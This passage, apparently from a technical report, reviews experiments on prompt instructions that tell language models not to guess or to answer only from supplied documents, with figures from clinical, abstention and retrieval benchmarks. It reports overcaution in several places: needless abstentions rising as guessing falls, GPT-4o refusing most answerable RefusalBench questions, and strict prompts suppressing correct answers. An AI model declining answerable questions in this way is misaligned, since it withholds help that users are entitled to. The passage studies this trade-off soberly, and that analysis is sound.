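A model answered the unanswerable question about the Scottish Parliament with a margin of +1.37. Another unanswerable question asked whether simple tools and data sharing could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis, and Llama 3B answered yes with a margin of +7.94. An instruction that lowered every margin by 2 points would stop the first answer but not the second. It would also stop answers to answerable questions with margins between 0 and 2.

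How bad this is depends on how much the margins for the two kinds of question overlap. Suppose the margins follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.811, and the model starts by answering 27% of unanswerable questions, as observed. Lowering that percentage then involves the following tradeoff.

| Unanswerable questions the model answers | Answerable questions it declines |
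|---|---|
| 27% | 26% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 5% | 65% |

The first row is close to the 29% of needless abstentions that the researchers observed, so the bell curves are a plausible assumption, though real margins won't follow them exactly. Needless abstention also rises faster as guessing gets rarer. Cutting guessing from 27% to 20% adds about one point of needless abstention per point of guessing removed, and cutting it from 10% to 5% adds nearly three.

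Differences between the models fit this picture. Three of them separate answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well, and yet make very different mistakes.

| Model | AUROC | Unanswerable, answer favoured | Answerable, abstention favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.859 | 16% | 37% |
| Gemma 12B | 0.878 | 26% | 16% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.875 | 36% | 9% |

Phi-4 guesses least and declines most, which is what one would expect if these models differed mainly in where the dividing line falls.

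Nguyen and colleagues also experimented on single models. When they amplified the abstention-promoting components up to threefold, the models answered 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%, but needless abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the other group of components had the opposite effect. This is the closest evidence for the trade-off, but the researchers changed the components directly, and an instruction in a prompt may act differently.

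Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a model is asked 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions, and is right whenever it answers an answerable one. Moving from the first row of the cost table to the third avoids about 8.5 wrong answers but gives up about 12.5 right ones. That is a net loss if the penalty is 1 point and a clear gain if it is 3.

Researchers with access to a model's token scores could test the assumption fairly easily by measuring the margins on the same questions with and without the instruction. A uniform shift doesn't change the ranking of the questions, so AUROC stays the same. If AUROC rises, the instruction has made the model better at discriminating as well as more cautious.

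### What could beat the trade-off

A model may be able to do better than a uniform shift. A system prompt is part of the input to every layer, so its effect need not be the same for all questions. "Don't guess" might have more effect where the model's support for an answer is weak, which is what the operator wants.

The models also seem to contain the information for a better decision. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to read the separate contributions of the circuit's components instead of the single margin they add up to. Decision accuracy rose from 69.2% to 81.4%, and needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Those figures imply that answers to unanswerable questions also fell, from 29.6% to about 24.5%. Shifting the margin uniformly can't reduce both errors at once. But on the benchmark with the missing document, unanswerable questions made up a larger share of those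 answered in seven of the ten models. The network also learned from examples labelled as answerable or not, which a sentence in a prompt doesn't provide.

Terven and colleagues got a similar effect by training a separate checker on 8,000 of the model's answers to predict which ones were likely to be right. Compared with a filter based on the model's own confidence, the checker raised the share of questions answered on the benchmark TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9%, and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, it beat the filter but still scored worse than never answering. An operator who relied on such a checker would need to test it on customers' actual questions.

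The assumption could also fail if a model reasons before it replies, because the margin describes the model's preference before it has written anything. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", again telling it to answer only if it knew, and it said 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D, so it had no need to guess or decline to answer.

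Extended reasoning can reveal that a question has no single answer. In *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues have a model approach a question from several angles and abstain if the answers conflict or if they agree that the information is lacking. Their example is who rings the bells at Notre Dame. Three leading models of 2025 answered "Quasimodo", a character in a novel, while considering the question historically brings up real people. The researchers report better abstention on four datasets without unnecessary abstentions. But reasoning can't supply a birthday that the model never read. In their study of the circuit, the same group cite large evaluations in which extended reasoning didn't reliably fix the failure to abstain.

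Search can supply some of those missing facts. A question about a birthday that the model can't answer from memory becomes answerable once the right page is in the input. But some birthdays are unlisted, and some questions have no answer. The benchmark with the missing document resembles a search that finds most of the necessary information, and there Ministral 14B still favoured an answer on 21% of the unanswerable questions. Accuracy scoring rewards guessing here too, so a developer who adds search but keeps the old tests still has a reason to prefer a model that guesses.

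## Experiments that add an instruction not to guess

Experiments that compare the same model with and without an anti-speculation instruction find widely different effects, and only some also measure how many correct answers the instruction prevents. The instruction removed a third of the errors in one experiment and all of them for two models in another. Much of that difference comes from how easily the models could identify when the instruction applied.

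### Invented details in clinical cases

Omar, Sorin and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested how models respond to invented medical details in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025). They wrote 300 patient cases, each containing one made-up lab test, sign or disease. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, the lab test "serum neurostatin" and the symptom "cardiac spiral sign". Six models produced 5,400 replies, or 300 per model in each of three conditions. A reply counted as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail, for instance by explaining what a high neurostatin level meant.

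According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the researchers tested one condition in which they added a single line to the prompt reminding the model that the information provided might be inaccurate. The mean hallucination rate fell from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, going from 53% to 23%.

Press coverage made the effect sound larger than it was. Omar told HealthDay that the line cut hallucinations "dramatically", and the phrase "nearly in half" also circulated. The mean rate fell by 22 percentage points, or a third. GPT-4o's rate fell by more than half, but the figures imply that the other five models averaged about 69% without the line and 48% with it. An operator using one of those five could expect the line to remove about three in ten hallucinations.

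Omar and colleagues also report that models adopted the invented detail 50% to 82% of the time "across models and prompting methods". This range can't include runs with the cautionary instruction, because GPT-4o's rate in those runs was 23%. Medical Economics (2025) gives a maximum of 83% for runs with no safety measures, which is consistent with the range covering only runs without the instruction. So without it, even the best model adopted the invented detail about half the time.

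For the third condition, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to zero. This brought no significant improvement, so elaborating on the invented detail was usually the model's most likely reply, and random sampling wasn't the main cause of the errors.

The caution to the models that their input might be wrong differs from an instruction not to guess, because a model could follow it without abstaining. The model could question the strange test and then answer the rest of the case. The models also had to work out which detail was suspect.

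The results also don't show whether the instruction made models more likely to reject real details. Every case contained an invented detail, so a model that dismissed every unfamiliar term would have scored a perfect 0%. Many real medical findings have odd names, such as the "sail sign" on an elbow X-ray, and an assistant that dismissed those would be unhelpful or even harmful. Measuring this would take a second set of cases with rare but real details.

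A scoping review, *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, classifies the test as one that doesn't mimic real-world use because it involves intentional misrepresentation. That seems right about intent, since doctors rarely make up lab tests to fool software, but a transcription error could easily put a meaningless name into a patient's notes. The 66% figure estimates what models do when a false detail is present, but doesn't measure how often false details occur.

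### A newer model that needed the caution more

Some of the same researchers later repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A single mitigation prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, which would correspond to 23 of 300 runs.

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without a caution but, assuming the two prompts were comparable, much better with one (about 8% against 23%). The better choice between them on this measure therefore depends on whether the prompt will include the caution. A newer model can evidently get better at following an instruction to be careful while guessing more readily without one.

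For the prompt to help so much, GPT-5 must also have been able to detect that most of the details were suspect, unless the prompt made it treat everything as suspect, which this design can't rule out. If GPT-5 could detect this, it didn't use that ability by default. The result is encouraging for anyone writing system prompts, but GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and none of these comparisons with and without the instruction tested a newer model.

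### An instruction that left no errors

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* reports a much stronger effect. The study gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the older GPT-3.5-turbo 50 questions in five groups of ten. In the first group, the supplied context was sufficient to answer. In the other four, the model was supposed to abstain:

- the context was empty or didn't contain the answer
- two sources contradicted each other
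- the context was on the right topic but left the answer out
- the question was unanswerable and the prompt demanded a confident answer anyway

With no instruction, GPT-4o gave an answer it should have withheld on 30% of the 50 questions, GPT-4o-mini on 38% and GPT-3.5-turbo on 50%. A system prompt telling the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient cut the rate to 0% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and to 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

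With the instruction, GPT-4o-mini made 19 fewer errors. Ten of those were in cases with contradictory sources, where the model had previously always chosen one source over the other. The study treated abstention as the right response, though many users would prefer a reply that laid out both sources and said they disagreed.

With the instruction added, each of the two GPT-4o models abstained on one of ten answerable questions. The study's figure of 10% over-abstention comes from this result and is a very rough estimate, since one failure in ten trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

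The instruction prevented 19 wrong answers and lost one right one, but four-fifths of the study's questions called for abstention, whereas customers mostly ask questions that have answers. If customers asked GPT-4o-mini 1,000 questions, 950 of them answerable, then at the study's rates the instruction would lose 95 right answers and prevent about 24 wrong ones. It would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did at least about four times as much harm as a right one did good. If the true over-abstention rate is 1%, the instruction would lose only about 10 right answers and would probably be worthwhile in almost every deployment. The study had ten answerable questions, too few to show whether an operator should expect a rate closer to 1% or 10%.

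A second test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, with the context left empty. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62.

These results show impressive obedience, but the test was narrow. It counted any answer as a hallucination, even a true one from the model's training, so a model that accurately corrected a popular myth failed. The models without the instruction all scored 100% hallucination, which is even less informative because they had no reason to begin with the required word ABSTAIN. Even "I don't have enough information to answer that" would have failed. The test also had no answerable questions, so a program that always printed ABSTAIN would have received a perfect score.

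### What a gate added

The same study compared the instruction with a gate, a program outside the model that blocks weakly supported answers. The gate computes

support deficit = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

and blocks the answer if the result exceeds 0.55. A is the agreement among three replies to the same question, P is how far the reply stays the same when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the reply's content words that appear in the supplied context. Each runs from 0 to 1.

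The gate did better than the instruction in the answerable group, where it let through every correct answer. But it failed in 70% of the cases with contradictory sources for both GPT-4o models. A model that sides with one source tends to do so every time, and its answer uses words from the context, so all three signals look acceptable. The lowest values reported for those failures (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26) give a deficit of about 0.54, just under the limit.

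With no context, C is zero, and the gate lets an answer through only if A and P add up to at least 1.35. It forced abstention on 98 to 100 of the 100 TruthfulQA questions, even for GPT-3.5-turbo, which had ignored the instruction on 38 of them. The gate therefore helps most when a model follows instructions poorly. Adding it to the instruction changed none of the overall scores for the two GPT-4o models on the 50 questions.

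The combined system blocks an answer if either the instruction or the gate would, so it should be at least as strict as the instruction alone. But GPT-4o-mini let two answers through with the combined system and none with the instruction alone. This is probably due to random variation between runs, and differences of a point or two in this study mean little.

### Why GPT-4o scored 0% in one test and 23% in another

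Both the clinical test and the TruthfulQA test included GPT-4o, so a difference in models can't explain the gap. The tasks differ in what the model has to detect. It can detect an empty context field from the input alone, but to catch "serum neurostatin", it has to recognise that a plausible name, in a case where everything else is real, matches nothing it has learned. Section 2's price rule and unverified-details rule differ in much the same way.

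The instructions also differed in content. One specified a condition and how to respond when it was met. The other included only a warning that the information might be inaccurate, with no guidance on whether to flag the odd test, ignore it or refuse the whole case. Replies in the clinical test were also free text, and an otherwise sensible reply could fail because one sentence took the invented detail seriously.

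| Experiment | Model | Failures without the instruction | Failures with it | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical cases, Omar and colleagues | Mean of six | 66% | 44% | Not measurable |
| Clinical cases, Omar and colleagues | GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | Not measurable |
| Clinical retest, Omar and colleagues | GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% | Not measurable |
| 50 questions, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* | GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 1 of 10 |
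| 100 questions without context, same study | GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | Not measurable |
| 100 questions without context, same study | GPT-3.5-turbo | 100% | 38% | Not measurable |

The clinical test is probably the better guide for most deployed assistants, even though its cases are artificial, because a customer's question rarely comes with an empty field marked "context". The result with no context is more relevant to operators whose software can detect that a search returned nothing, but that software could send the "I don't know" itself, so they hardly need the model's judgement.

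### A long prompt on twenty datasets

AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, is much broader. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions, sorted into six kinds of difficulty: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. In one failure, OLMo 7B, a small open model, was told that a college counsellor was advising Betty and James, and was asked who wanted to major in a science or technology subject. It answered Betty, and supported this by quoting a sentence about her interest in computer science that was not in the question.

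Kirichenko and colleagues then tried a system prompt containing the instruction "don't provide a guess" and telling the model to reply "I don't know" when there is too little evidence for a definite answer. Abstention recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models. They plot the increase without stating its size, so it can't be compared with the 22 points in the clinical test. They also report no significant drop in precision or in responses to questions that deserved a response.

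The sentence about guessing is a small part of that prompt. The prompt also gives December 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff, rules out personal opinions, and tells the model to ask for clarification when a question is nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption. In multiple-choice questions, the model should choose an option only if the question contains enough information. These rules correspond closely to the benchmark's six categories. The experiment tests all these instructions together, so the gain might come mostly from the descriptions of what to look for. That would fit the contrast between GPT-4o's two scores, where naming the condition also seemed to matter. Testing the prompt with and without the sentence about guessing would be an easy way to settle the question.

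Room for improvement also varies by category. Without the special prompt, Llama 3.1 8B already abstained on 95% of the outdated questions but only 53% of the questions with false premises. The average over all the datasets could therefore rise a lot without any improvement on the kind of question a particular operator's customers ask.

The steady precision is a good sign, but the prompt may still have made the model decline more questions it could have answered. Suppose a model is given 1,000 unanswerable and 1,000 answerable questions, and abstains on 600 of the first and 30 of the second. Its precision is 600/630, or 95%. If a prompt raises those numbers to 800 and 40, precision is still 95%, but the model now declines ten more answerable questions. That is a small loss compared with 200 more correct abstentions. The same change in rates would look worse on a help line where nearly every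 question is answerable, because more of the added abstentions would be mistakes.

The grading could also make the prompt look more effective than it is. For outdated questions, the judge model's instructions count an approximate answer as an abstention if it includes a disclaimer about the knowledge cutoff, and the system prompt encourages that disclaimer. A model can therefore raise its recall by adding a sentence about December 2023 to the same guess. The judge was also shown the label stating whether abstention was appropriate, with a warning that the label might be unreliable. If it relied on the label in borderline cases, both recall and precision would be too high. That bias would partly cancel when comparing two prompts, but not entirely if the special prompt produced more borderline replies.

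### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Kirichenko and colleagues say the prompt is useful in practice but unlikely to fix what they see as the underlying fault, a failure to reason about uncertainty. Their main evidence comes from two models that other developers had trained further to write out long chains of reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
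| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, the same model with reasoning training | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, the same model with reasoning training | 80% | 43% |

Accuracy rose by 3 and 5 points, while recall fell by 20 and 28 points. Letting s1.1 reason for longer generally raised accuracy further but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The pattern was less clear for OpenAI's o1, whose recall on the science questions was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

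The models' written reasoning often mentions that information is missing. One question, with four answer options, asked how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall when it was 3 metres above the ground. The researchers had removed the sentences giving the rest of the problem. s1.1 wrote several times that the ladder's length was missing, tried 5 metres and 6 metres, wrote that it was going in circles, and then gave 6√2 as its final answer without any caveat.

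This example is some evidence against the claim that the models can't reason about uncertainty. The model found the gap but failed at the last step, when it picked an option instead of reporting the gap. A system prompt might well help at that step. The test may also have contributed to the failure, because the researchers inserted the words "Final Answer:" after s1.1's reasoning, a fairly strong hint that an answer should follow.

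However, when Kirichenko and colleagues let the judge read the reasoning as well as the answer, recall rose but precision fell. Precision fell especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work, so its reasoning contains doubts about answerable questions too. An instruction to abstain whenever doubts come up would therefore lose many right answers, and the model would need a way to tell serious doubts from habitual ones. Prompting can probably recover some of the lost abstentions, but how many depends on how informative the doubts are, which the researchers didn't measure separately.

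### Naming a number

A threshold instruction at least specifies how cautious the model should be. The experiment by Kalai and colleagues with stated penalties can test whether models comply, because each penalty implies a threshold. A model's total falls below zero exactly when the share of its attempted answers that are right is lower than that threshold. Without the answer-twice method, all four models had negative totals at the two highest penalties, so they broke the rule even on average. They may have overestimated their chances of being right or given the penalty too little weight, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. It also doesn't show how much worse they would have done without a stated penalty.

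A positive total would not have proved compliance either. Suppose a model with an 80% threshold answers 70 questions on which it has a 99% chance of being right and 30 on which it has a 40% chance. About 81% of its answers are right, so its total is positive, although it should have declined all 30 of the harder questions. A test of compliance would need to examine the answers the model was least sure of. It would also repeat the questions at several thresholds, such as 60% and 90%, to see whether the model declines more of them as the threshold rises or ignores the number.

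For now, an operator shouldn't expect to get a particular error rate by putting the number in a system prompt. It is slower to measure the error rate on real questions and adjust the wording until the rate is acceptable, but this doesn't depend on how well the model can judge whether it is 80% confident.

### Instructions that increase guessing

An instruction unrelated to guessing can make a model less truthful. Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, found in its Phare benchmark that asking for short answers reduced Gemini 1.5 Pro's hallucination resistance from 84% to 64%. If resistance is the share of replies free of hallucination, failures more than doubled, from 16% to 36%. The 20-point loss is close to the 22-point gain from the clinical caution.

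A plausible reason is that correcting a mistake takes more words than going along with it. For example, AbstentionBench includes a false-premise question about when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. A model can accept the premise by giving a year, but to answer properly it has to say that Orwell didn't write the book, and perhaps that Mark Twain did. A strict length limit favors the shorter reply.

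This is only loosely relevant to the rule in Claude's system prompt to keep disclaimers short. That rule limits caveats, not the length of the main answer, so it should not stop Claude from correcting a false premise, because the correction belongs in the main answer. The conflict is more serious when an operator writes "reply in one sentence" above "never guess", since the first instruction may undo whatever the second one gains.

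Giskard also found that models were less likely to correct a false claim when the user stated it confidently. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, the instruction did withstand a related kind of pressure. GPT-4o-mini answered half of the ten unanswerable questions that came with a demand for confidence, but none of them once the system prompt told it to abstain. However, an explicit demand for confidence is easier to recognise than a false claim made calmly and confidently.

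### Rankings and the prompts behind them

Published rankings of models are hard to use for choosing an assistant that won't guess, because the tests give the models different instructions. In the main comparison on AbstentionBench, run without the special prompt, Qwen2.5 32B came first with an average recall of 71%, followed by GPT-4o at 69% and Llama 3.1 405B at 68%. Llama 3.1 8B, about a fiftieth the size of the 405B model, reached 66%, the same as o1. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the leaders' scores are too close for their order to mean much.

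On AA-Omniscience, by contrast, every model had a system prompt stating that admitting ignorance was better than being wrong. The benchmark's ranking therefore reflects both a model's knowledge and how well it follows a mild instruction against speculation. These two effects can't be separated because every run included the instruction.

*KGHaluBench*, which covers 25 models, instead uses prompts that encourage an answer. A typical question asks for an overview of the actor Robin Williams in about 200 words and says that the reply "must include" his occupation, place of birth and children. The template doesn't give the model the option of saying that it doesn't know, so a model that follows it literally has to provide all three facts.

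The scoring rewards abstention, but the template doesn't mention this. A reply earns one point for each correct fact, up to three, and a complete abstention earns one point. Answering therefore scores better on average when each fact has more than about a one-in-three chance of being correct. This threshold allows much more guessing than the 75% or 80% an operator might have in mind.

The rule also gives no credit for admitting uncertainty about part of an answer, because it counts a missing fact as incorrect. A model that gives Williams's occupation and children but admits it isn't sure where he was born scores two points, the same as if it had guessed the birthplace wrong, so guessing can raise its score but never lower it. Yet a good anti-speculation instruction is supposed to make a model state the facts it knows and admit which ones it doesn't.

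On the clinical cases, adding one caution to the prompt moved GPT-5 from behind GPT-4o to well ahead of it, so the prompt can greatly affect how models rank. An operator comparing models would do better to test them with the system prompt it plans to use, on a mix of questions like those its customers send, and to count lost answers as well as errors.

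## Experiments that restrict answers to supplied documents

An instruction to answer only from supplied documents seems easier to follow than "don't guess", because the model can check an answer against text in its input instead of judging how well it remembers the answer. In experiments, such instructions sharply reduce answers from memory. But models often misjudge whether a passage answers the question, and a model that follows the instruction perfectly will repeat any mistake in the documents.

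### From search to answer

A typical source-only assistant works in four steps:

1. The operator's software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question.
2. It adds the best matches to the model's input, alongside the question.
3. The system prompt tells the model to use only those passages, and what to reply if they don't contain the answer.
4. The model writes the reply.

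*Reduce hallucination*, a guide from the search-software company Meilisearch, includes a sample prompt for the third step. The prompt tells the model never to fill gaps with general knowledge, and to reply "I could not find this information in our documentation" when the search results are insufficient. The software can control which documents reach the model, but it can't remove what the model learned in training, some of which the model needs to read the passages.

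Suppose a customer asks a shoe shop's assistant how long they have to return a pair, and the right answer is 30 days.

| What the search supplies | Likely error | Reply from a perfectly obedient model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about returns | A guess based on other shops | "I couldn't find this" |
| The policy for another country | "14 days" | "I found only the policy for another country" |
| Two pages, one with 14 days and one with 30 | Whichever the model picks | Depends on what the prompt says about contradictions |
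| The right page, but the model learned "14 days" in training | "14 days" | "30 days" |
| The right page, with the misprint "300 days" | "300 days" | "300 days" |

Obedience prevents the guess, the foreign deadline and the answer from memory. With the misprint, it guarantees a wrong answer.

### A refund question under three prompts

Now suppose the shop's whole policy is "Return unworn shoes within 30 days of delivery for a full refund. Include the receipt." A customer asks how long the refund will take to reach their card, which the policy doesn't cover. These replies are invented:

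| Prompt | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| The policy, then the question | "Refunds usually take 5 to 10 business days." |
| The same, with "answer according to the document" | "The policy doesn't give a time for refunds." |
| The same, with a fixed sentence for missing answers | "The document does not provide an answer." |

The first reply may be true of this shop, but the customer can't tell that it didn't come from the policy. With the second prompt, the assistant could make a subtler mistake, such as answering "within 30 days", which gives the deadline for returning shoes as the time for a refund. The fixed sentence is useful because the shop's software can detect it and pass the customer to a member of staff.

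It can also hide useful information. If the customer asks how to return the shoes and when the money will arrive, a model that replies only with the fixed sentence leaves out the part it can answer. Meilisearch gives the model a worked example for such cases. If a user asks it to compare the battery life of two phones, the model should report the figures it found and say which one is missing.

For *AI Hallucinates When You Ask The Wrong Question*, Robert Buccigrossi, an executive at the contractor TCG, tried these three prompts on four models. Buccigrossi paired each of five paragraphs with five questions, only one of which concerned the paragraph. With the bare question, GPT-4o kept to the text 20% of the time, so it evidently answered every unrelated question from memory (correctly). Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to the text 60% of the time. With either of the other prompts, all four models kept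 to the text every time. The fixed sentence changed only the wording of the refusals.

This illustrates the effect but is weak evidence about refund questions. One of Buccigrossi's paragraphs describes a loom, and an unrelated question concerns axolotls, so the mismatch is obvious. It is harder to spot with the shop's policy, which is about refunds and omits only one fact. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* includes ten questions of this harder kind. GPT-4o-mini answered three of them with no instruction and none when told to abstain. This is slight evidence that the instruction can work when the mismatch is less obvious.

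### When the document and the model's memory disagree

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives an example of a document that conflicts with what a model learned in training. A passage names David Nutter as the director of the film *Supercock*, whereas the model learned that it was Gus Trikonis. According to the paper, the right reply is Nutter if the question begins "Based on this document" and Trikonis if it begins "Based on your own knowledge". An assistant restricted to supplied documents should give the document's answer. A shop that shortened its return period last month needs this behaviour, because the model may have learned the old period.

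How strictly the operator words the instruction affects how often the model prefers the document to its own answer. *ClashEval* (2024) gave GPT-4 documents that could contradict its own answers, with one of three prompts. The strict prompt ruled out previous knowledge, the standard one told the model to use the retrieved text, and the loose one invited it to use reasonable judgement. Under the loose prompt, GPT-4 preferred the document less often than under the strict one, and its preference fell more steeply as the probability it had given its original answer rose. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result makes sense because the loose prompt allows the model to overrule the document.

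*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* attributes this resistance to how often and how consistently the training text stated a fact. If so, a model is less likely to resist an operator's obscure internal rules than rules that contradict something widely repeated. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites work on attention heads that favour either the supplied text or the model's memory. Some of these heads switch from one to the other when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so an instruction that works for one contradiction may not work for a similar one.

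A strict instruction also suppresses correct answers from memory. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) gave six models questions with the line "No facts are available" in place of the supporting facts. It compared a strict prompt, which limited answers to supplied facts, with a permissive one, which didn't. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a reply matches the correct answer, was 0.299 with the permissive prompt and 0.035 with the strict one. With a second strict wording, the average was 0.019, so the effect didn't depend on one phrase.

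The models did as they were told, so this counts as high adherence. The scores don't show whether the strict prompt was worthwhile, because F1 gives no credit for abstaining and so doesn't measure how many wrong answers the prompt prevented. The paper also cautions that this condition arises in evaluations but not in working systems. That seems to overstate how reliable working systems are, since their searches sometimes return nothing. But the paper is right that the drop doesn't measure how much the instruction lowers scores when the search finds the correct facts.

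### True passages about the wrong year

Retrieval often returns a passage that is true but concerns a different year, place or person. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect of such passages with that of false ones. Its 959 multiple-choice questions all include "Insufficient information" as an option. For example, a question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. The true passage gives the 2016 figure, and the false one states that this figure applied in 2015, so both point to the same wrong answer.

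The researchers tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They used only questions that a model answered correctly without a passage, so any switch to the wrong answer had to come from the passage. The prompt for these runs had no instruction about how to use the passages.

| Passages supplied | Model switches to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| True, but about another year, place or person | 29.3% |
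| False | 75.4% |
| True but about another year, place or person, plus the correct passage | 0.9% |
| False, plus the correct passage | 21.0% |

Supplying the correct passage almost eliminated the damage from a true passage about the wrong case, but it helped much less against a false passage. Models chose the wrong answer 38.1% of the time when the false passage came first and 3.9% of the time when it came second. An operator whose search ranks an outdated page above the current one could therefore get many more errors than one whose search ranks the current page first.

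In a separate task on 200 of the questions, Wang and colleagues asked the models whether the mismatched passage applied. The models correctly said it didn't in only 62.4% of cases, although the passage explicitly stated its year, place or person. Even in those cases, they chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time when answering the question itself. This resembles the ladder problem in AbstentionBench, where a model identified a missing length and answered anyway.

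The researchers then added an instruction to use only passages that applied to the question and abstain otherwise. It roughly halved the errors from mismatched passages, mainly because the models abstained far more often. Abstaining follows the instruction when the only passage is about the wrong year, but accuracy also fell when the correct passage was there. The models had become more cautious in general, much as they would if the instruction lowered every margin between answering and abstaining.

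Larger models may well do better. These six models had to reply with a single letter, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning in the Qwen models that offer it. The models therefore could not write "this passage is about 2016" before answering, which might have helped them detect the problem.

### Passages with deliberate flaws

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested more kinds of flaw. They started with questions that leading models could answer from the supplied text, then had language models edit the question or text to introduce a problem. For example, a passage might contain two different revenue figures for the same company, or a question might be about a city's average income when the passage contains only two people's salaries. Other edits removed a necessary fact, made a term ambiguous, added a false premise or turned the question into a request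 for an opinion.

Each flaw came in three strengths. The model was supposed to answer when the flaw was mild, because the question was still answerable, and to refuse at the two stronger levels. The prompt required each model either to answer or to give a code for its reason for refusing. A refusal counted as correct only if the code was right.

With one passage per question, Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy, at 73.0%, while the small open model OLMo-2 1B scored 5.1%. With ten passages per question, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 47.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet fell to 36.1%. Giving Claude up to 4,096 tokens of extra reasoning improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

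These scores understate how well the models avoided false answers. A model that refuses because it finds information missing, when the problem is a contradiction, has still avoided a false answer. Models often made this mistake, and a quarter of all their predictions on the single-passage test were "missing information". The reason still matters to an operator, who needs to run another search if information is missing but have the pages edited if they are contradictory.

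GPT-4o had the opposite problem. It failed to refuse only 4.3% of the time on the single-passage test, but it refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, the same model declined one answerable question in ten. The answerable questions in RefusalBench contain mild flaws, which probably explains much of the difference, and customers' ordinary questions should cause fewer needless refusals than those did. Models that made fewer needless refusals generally missed more necessary ones (a correlation of −0.78).

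Muhamed and colleagues did not test models without the instruction to refuse, so RefusalBench measures how well models apply it but not how much it changes their answers. The flaws are also synthetic. An expert who checked a sample approved 93.1% of the single-passage cases and 88.3% of the ten-passage cases, so roughly one in nine of the latter may have been faulty, which is too few to explain a best score below 50%.

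An operator can build a more relevant test from its own documents. *Know Or Not* (2025) provides software for this and demonstrates it on four areas of Singapore public policy, including a simple pension FAQ and complex health-insurance terms. The assistant's documents don't cover the test questions, and the assistant should either answer correctly or abstain.

The amount of supplied text matters as well as its quality. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) asked 35 models about things that didn't exist in the supplied documents. With 32,000 tokens of text (roughly 24,000 words), 17 of the 35 invented answers to more than a quarter of these questions, even at each model's most favourable settings. GLM 4.5 did so on only 1.19%. Model size was a poor guide, since Llama 3.1 70B invented answers to 49.50% and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to 39.98%. At 200,000 tokens, the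 lowest rate for any model was 10.25%.

The study varied temperature, text length and hardware but not the instruction, so it doesn't show whether stricter wording would have closed the gap. It does give operators a reason not to supply every document they have.

### Long answers from one document

A summary has more room for unsupported detail than a one-line answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., 2025) reports results from FACTS Grounding v2, Google's benchmark for long answers about a document. Each task includes a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as summarizing it, and a system instruction to use only the document. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, check each reply, which fails if it contains any claim that needs support but has none in the prompt.

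If judges checked only whether the supplied documents support a reply, a model could do well by writing almost nothing. One reply in the paper says wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges. That is fully supported, but the user had asked for the main advantages and disadvantages in a detailed report. The judges therefore also fail replies that don't properly address the request.

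| Model | Score on FACTS Grounding v2 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% |

Newer models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), which announced these results, highlights that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on search questions and 35% fewer on questions answered from memory. But Gemini 3 Pro scored five points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on grounding. The ranking dates from December 2025, so operators can't use it to compare the models of autumn 2026.

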